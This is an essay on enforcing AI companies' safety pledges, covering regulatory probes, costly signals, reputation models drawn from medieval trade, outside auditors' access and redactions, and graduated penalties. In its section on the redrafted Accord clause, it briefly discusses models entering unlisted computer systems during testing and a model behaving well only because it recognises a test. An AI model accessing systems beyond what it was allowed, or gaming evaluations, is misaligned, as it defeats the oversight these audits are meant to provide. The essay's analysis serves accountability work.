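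Staff can notice a breach more easily than customers can. Anthropic says it will share the full risk reports with most of its employees and let them report suspected violations anonymously. Karnofsky expects internal pressure to enforce the new roadmap, since missing a public goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. But employees who own shares would lose money if a penalty harmed the business.

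Graders lowered grades less than their criticism might suggest. Between the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes, OpenAI's overall grade fell, Meta's rose, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. Overall grades are a poor measure of the penalty for weakening any one pledge, because they cover so many indicators that a company can make up for it with improvements elsewhere.

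Officials have taken the most visible action, but on consumer protection grounds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the investigation concerns the danger that their technology may pose to consumers.

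The agency also sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the agency requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The marketing materials could make safety pledges part of the case if the companies used those pledges to attract customers. The agency can issue a subpoena to gather evidence without having found wrongdoing.

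Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, claiming that it violated consumer protection laws, though such a claim does not have to involve a safety pledge.

A company can harm its users without breaking a promise, and skipping a promised test may harm no one. A claim that a company misled its customers would come closer to alleging a broken pledge, since proving it means comparing the company's words with the facts. But telling customers that a product is safe is different from promising to pause development at a certain threshold. Counting these suits as penalties for broken safety pledges would require evidence that the officials acted because of the pledges, or would have acted less firmly without them.

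The suits could still affect how people judge the pledges. A court may force OpenAI to disclose documents that help outsiders decide what the company knew. Customers might also trust OpenAI's safety claims less, including some that are true.

### Holding back a model as a signal

A company accused of racing ahead can try to restore trust by giving something up. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a committee of British MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that he said the model did not refuse enough requests and had not made enough progress on alignment. He offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously.

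Political scientists call such acts costly signals. A brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds. A government or company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, or pay the cost at the start. It can also take on continuing costs, such as regular verification, or pay at the start for something that may earn the money back later.

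Anthropic's old pledge constrained it only to the extent that observers were prepared to penalise a revision. The credibility of its new risk reports depends more on the continuing expense of producing them. If OpenAI scrapped a model it could have sold, it gave up revenue whether or not anyone remembered an earlier promise.

How much this should reassure observers depends on how likely a careless company would be to do the same. Suppose they initially think OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless. If six in ten careful companies would scrap such a model but only two in ten careless ones would, the decision raises the probability that OpenAI is careful to 75 per cent. But a careless company might also scrap a model because it sold poorly in trials, a better one was nearly ready, or officials were already investigating. If five in ten careless companies would scrap the model, the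 probability rises only to about 55 per cent.

Outsiders would also need to know how much revenue OpenAI gave up and how serious the model's faults were. If the faults would have driven away customers anyway, scrapping the model was ordinary quality control. The decision is evidence about OpenAI's attitude to safety, which is how Duff Gordon presented it, but it does not show whether the company kept its earlier promises. A company can hold back one model for good reasons after breaking a promise about another.

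### Why growth does not prove there was no penalty

A penalty is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if observers had not objected, so Anthropic may have been penalized for dropping its pledge even though it grew.

Suppose a company has sales of 100 and would double them in a year if everyone accepted its new policy. Some customers object, and its sales rise only to 180. Someone who looks only at its accounts will see that sales grew by 80 per cent, but not that they would have been 200 without the objections.

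Now suppose that keeping the old promise would have forced the company to pause, and that sales would then have reached only 150. Rewriting the promise still left it 30 better off. Observers did penalize the company, but not enough to make it keep its word. We can't tell from growth alone whether observers imposed no penalty or an insufficient one, and the remedies differ. Better information might help if observers did not know about the change, but they would need a stronger sanction if they knew and objected and the company's gain still exceeded the penalty.

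The timing of such decisions makes the comparison harder. A company has most reason to drop a pledge to pause when it expects its next models to sell well, so rapid growth will often follow for reasons unrelated to how observers reacted. A fall in sales after a disputed breach would not prove that customers were punishing the company either, since a competitor might have released a better model.

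A more informative test would compare similar customers who had and had not heard about the change. Researchers could also look for a sudden change in hiring or contracts on the day of the announcement, as Jiang, Kim and Lu did with share prices after companies missed their emissions targets. Even these methods would miss some losses. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the revision made future coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. If a competitor later refuses to join a shared pause because it does not trust Anthropic to comply, the loss may never appear in Anthropic's sales.

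## Ways to help observers agree on a breach

A customer who wants to punish a company for breaking a safety pledge needs to know what the pledge required, what the company did, and whether other customers will act too. Economists have mostly studied how to get people to act together, with medieval merchants as their main example.

### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled merchants like those at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Any two merchants might rarely meet again, so a cheat had little to fear from his victim, and nobody could keep track of everyone else's conduct. The merchants in the model therefore use a private judge, who cannot seize goods or jail anyone. A deal goes like this:

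1. Each merchant pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and neither has one, they trade honestly. Otherwise each expects the other to cheat.
3. If one cheats, the other can pay to complain, but only if he paid the first fee.
4. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages and records the judgment if he refuses.

Suppose honest trade brings each merchant 2 and cheating gains 1, as in the running game. The first fee is 0.2, a complaint costs 0.3, and damages are 2. A cheat who pays the damages does worse than if he had been honest. If he refuses to pay, nobody will trade honestly with him again, and at δ = 0.9 he loses future trade worth 1.8 × 9 = 16.2. His victim complains because the damages of 2 exceed the 0.3 cost of complaining. A merchant who skips the first fee saves 0.2 but loses that day's honest trade. Everyone therefore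 has a reason to check records, give evidence and join the boycott, although each costs something.

When the judge supplies this information and damages equal the gain from cheating, merchants need a discount factor (δ) of about 0.36, only slightly more than the 1/3 they would need if they could all see every deal for free.

A similar register for AI pledges could list each ruling against a company and whether the company has since put the matter right. Customers could check one page instead of reading hundreds of pages of safety reports. But in the model, the judge always discovers who cheated, and the merchants already agree on what counts as cheating.

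### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, drop the assumption that people agree on what is wrong. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, and losing only one of them would not deter it from cheating. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as a wrong, so to walk away after the same acts, they need a public source that classifies acts as wrongful or acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast call this source a common logic. A common logic can deter the seller even if only the buyers punish it.

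A buyer must then be willing to join a boycott over something that did not harm her. Suppose joining costs her 1, and protection against everything she considers wrong would be worth 2 a month. If the public classification covers a share s of those wrongs, it is worth 2s a month to her. If the arrangement would collapse without her, she joins as long as

1 ≤ 2sδ / (1 − δ).

The share s needs to be only about 6 per cent at δ = 0.9, but half at δ = 0.5. A patient buyer would therefore support a classification that misses most of what she cares about. In a large group, however, the arrangement would survive without her, so she might leave the boycott to others.

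Hadfield and Weingast use this need for coordination to explain several features of law. People can predict one another's reactions only if the classification of conduct is public and reasonably stable, and they will support it only if they expect it to protect them too. An AI company's own safety group cannot easily provide such a classification, because its reasoning is mostly private and customers have no way to bring it a case.

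### What the medieval evidence supports

The economist Avner Greif found evidence of collective punishment in the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They served as one another's agents in distant ports. In Greif's account, they spread news of misconduct by letter, and all of them refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the trader.

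Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread the letters and disagreed with Greif. They argued that the Maghribis also used courts, and that the letters contain too few examples of boycotts to show that a closed coalition enforced contracts. Greif replied that they had misread the evidence.

The same two historians, Edwards and Ogilvie, challenge the account of the fairs in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* They find that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. A merchant who ignored a ruling could therefore face officials with the power to enforce it, as well as a damaged reputation. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some research casts doubt on whether the law merchant, the body of customary rules behind the model, ever existed as a legal code.

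The model of the judge still shows that records can be enough in principle, but the history gives little reason to think that they usually are. AI pledges are also in a mixed position, since California's law backs some of them.

### Institutions that issue reputations

A shared judge also stops disagreements from spreading through a community, as Bob's mistake about Ann did. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, modelled a society in which people start out judging one another separately but can switch to the verdicts of an institution that monitors behaviour and broadcasts reputations. Those who follow the institution earn more, so others copy them, and once the practice has spread, it is hard to displace. This works under four social norms, including some that perform poorly when people judge alone.

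The benefit depends on how often the institution is right and how many people believe it. We can estimate both effects under Stern Judging, where the opinions of people who judge alone become random, so they approve of half of all donors whatever the donors do. If a share μ of the institution's verdicts are wrong and a share h of the community follows the institution, helping a good person raises a donor's expected future help by 3h(1 − 2μ). Donors keep helping if this is more than the cost of helping, which is 1.

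| Institution's error rate | Share of people who must follow its verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 83% |

An institution that is wrong a third of the time fails even if everyone believes it. Errors and disbelief also reinforce each other, because people who notice a wrong verdict may stop following the institution just when it needs more followers.

Relying on a single interpreter also creates a risk that all observers make the same mistake at once. If a hundred customers judge an honest company separately each month, and each wrongly condemns it 10 per cent of the time, it loses about ten of them in a typical month. If they all follow one auditor with the same error rate, it usually loses none, but about one month in ten it loses them all. The average loss is the same, but a small company might not survive losing every customer at once.

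A panel can reduce this risk. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that an institution's size and its tolerance of bad behaviour both affect cooperation. The next table shows why, using three judges who each err independently 10 per cent of the time. The last column uses the earlier formula for shared evidence, in which perfect evidence gives a payoff of 2.

| Votes needed to declare a breach | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Best average payoff |
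|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 99.9% | 1.63 |
| Two | 2.8% | 97.2% | 1.97 |
| Three | 0.1% | 72.9% | 2.00 |

Requiring all three judges to vote that a breach occurred almost eliminates false alarms, but the panel then misses more than a quarter of breaches, so the penalty has to be larger to deter breaches. No voting rule helps if the judges all rely on the same faulty test.

A panel can also be honest and accurate but serve only some of the people affected. Ogilvie's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* argues that the fairs flourished while rulers offered their institutions to everyone and declined when rulers favoured privileged groups. AI companies could cause a similar problem by setting up a panel that only they can ask for rulings.

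### Terms that readers can check

Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments of 2023, recommended that future pledges use precise terms and target what each type of company does, because a company that trains models cannot take the same precautions as one that builds products on them. They also recommended that companies publish enough about their conduct for outsiders to verify it.

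A vague clause in the 2026 Accord could change a lot under these recommendations. The signatories promised "robust internal controls" to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Here is one possible redraft, limited to models that a company is training or testing.

| Part of the clause | Redraft |
|---|---|
| Duty | No model in training or testing will log in to, or run code on, a computer system outside a list that the company gave its auditor beforehand. The list may include only systems whose owners have agreed. |
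| Test | Every three months, the auditor gives the newest model 1,000 tasks of the auditor's own in a sealed network that includes unlisted systems. If the model enters one, the company keeps that model in sealed networks until it passes a new test. |
| Evidence | The company keeps full logs for two years, lets the auditor read them, and reports any entry into an unlisted system within 72 hours. |
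| Date | The clause applies from 31 January 2027. Any change covers only models whose training starts at least 90 days after the company publishes the change. |
| Who decides | A panel of three rules by majority within 30 days and publishes its reasons. The company picks one member, a government testing body picks another, and those two pick the third. |

The redraft makes every entry into an unlisted system a breach, regardless of the company's controls or anyone's intent, so strict and lenient readers should agree on whether a breach occurred. The company could also no longer narrow the promise just before releasing a model that would break it.

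The redraft's precision narrows its coverage. It leaves out models that customers use, because an agent that books flights, for example, has to log in to websites that no developer could list in advance. A company could comply fully with the redraft and still neglect the risk from those models.

A model can also pass the test and still enter unlisted systems later. One that does so in 3 out of every 1,000 tasks would pass about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If the company then ran 100,000 similar tasks a day, it could expect about 300 entries a day. The model might behave well only because it recognises the test, or the company might train it on similar tasks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this worry about alignment benchmarks, since it is often hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has learned to do well on the benchmark.

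Precise terms also go out of date. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level's protections, without fully keeping this promise. Its policy by then contained capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests for warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

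Because the promise was specific, a journalist could find the gap by reading two documents. But Anthropic's main list of versions did not mention that the company had dropped the promise, so readers had to open a linked file to find the change. A company can update its terms without hiding anything if each new version begins with a list of the promises it removes or weakens.

### Letting an outsider see the evidence

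OpenAI held most of the evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so better wording would not have settled the question. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed that outside auditors use secure access to confidential information to check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Their four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, customers could judge how much to rely on a clean report.

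Anthropic has since let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with access like an employee's. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms:

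| Subject | Terms for METR |
|---|---|
| Staff | Six people with company hardware and office space |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they hide |

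Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that a walled-off team at METR can publicly call the cuts excessive. METR promised to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. A customer who reads that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic therefore also needs to know which evaluators they were.

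### What METR could and could not tell the public

Such access can help an outside reviewer assess a company's claims, as METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) read the report and some confidential material, and said publicly in May that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

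Six months later, METR examined Anthropic's next case in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not make this sort of judgement about OpenAI's research model after the Hugging Face incident.

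On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trusted METR's honesty could not check its judgement.

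Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check but argues that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details might increase the risk that METR was studying. METR's project began well before the October arrangement and gave Anthropic wider rights to redact than the new terms do, so it does not test those terms.

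Access did not remove all disagreement about the threshold either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the study. From her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, it appeared to her that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. In its formal review of the July models, METR had said only that crossing an early warning threshold was plausible. Such differences are to be expected if, as Cotra argues in her own essay, companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

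Companies can also dispute what they promised about auditors, as OpenAI's arrangement shows. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that these agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

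Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know where the gap is.

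### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor with good access may hesitate to use it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay came out a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the ban on vetoes in those terms does not address the concern about revocation.

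METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But the companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR acknowledged in it that its relationships with the companies had shaped the process. A company could leave without any public announcement, and METR challenged few redactions.

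Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another evaluator, has a more direct financial tie to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

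An auditor's dependence on the company it audits makes a clean report less reliable, but it need not weaken an adverse one. Suppose a company breaks its promise in 20 per cent of cases, and an auditor reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time. If the auditor always reports what it finds, a clean report means a 3 per cent chance of a breach. If it issues a clean report in place of half its adverse findings to protect the relationship, that chance rises to 13 per cent. An adverse report means a 69 per cent chance of a breach in both cases. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report therefore deserves full weight even from readers who doubt METR's independence, though they have more reason to discount its reassurance.

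A field experiment supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Random assignment and a central fund would be no harder to arrange for AI audits, but repeat measurements would be, because judging whether an AI model can act autonomously is much harder than measuring smoke.

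### Matching the response to the doubt

Observers will still face unclear cases, so they also need to decide how to respond to them. Suppose a public report can be clean, doubtful or clearly adverse, with these probabilities:

| | Doubtful | Clearly adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Company kept its promise | 18% | 2% |
| Company broke its promise | 35% | 40% |

A company still gains 1 by breaking its promise, so a breach must raise its expected penalty by at least 1. If observers impose the same penalty for doubtful and clearly adverse reports, that penalty must be 1.82, and an honest company loses 0.36 on average. If they punish only clearly adverse reports, the penalty must be 2.63, but an honest company's average loss falls to 0.05. Observers should therefore overlook doubtful reports if they can make the penalty for clearly adverse ones large enough.

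If the largest possible penalty is 2, punishing only clear breaches is too weak, and observers must also impose a penalty of about 1.4 for doubtful reports. This raises an honest company's average loss to 0.29, which is still a smaller loss than if observers treated clear and doubtful evidence alike.

A company that controls its own records can exploit this leniency. If it learns to break its promise in ways that produce clear evidence only 5 per cent of the time, a penalty of 2.63 for clear evidence raises its expected loss by only 0.08. Observers can respond by asking for more evidence when a report is doubtful and treating an unexplained refusal as a breach. An honest company can then show that it kept its promise, for example by giving an auditor the test results it cannot publish. If observers had applied this rule to corporate emissions targets, the companies that stopped reporting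 would have gained nothing by doing so.

Forgiveness works better if observers agree on it in advance. In the models of indirect reciprocity, people who forgive privately can end up condemning people who don't forgive. In the law merchant model, a cheat who pays the damages keeps a clean record, and everyone ended their boycott of Abun ben Zedaka once he paid compensation. A public register of AI rulings could list an expiry date for each entry and what the company must do to have it removed sooner. Without such a date, some customers would return after a month while others never would.

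The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems often used graduated penalties, small for a first offence and larger for repeated or serious ones. A small first penalty does little harm if the accusation was wrong, and a second accusation provides more evidence. For AI pledges, a large customer could ask for an explanation after a first adverse ruling, pause new contracts after a second, and leave after a third. Competing customers might run into antitrust problems if they planned this together, but each could publish its own plan.

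The companies may be poorly placed to set the penalties themselves. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups, then had them play a public goods game with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the researchers fixed the rules and set high punishments, both types of group generally made the large contributions required. When members could vote to change the rules, the uncooperative groups did not develop institutions that sustained high cooperation. The Accord's signatories are much like the groups that voted, because they plan to set its standards together.
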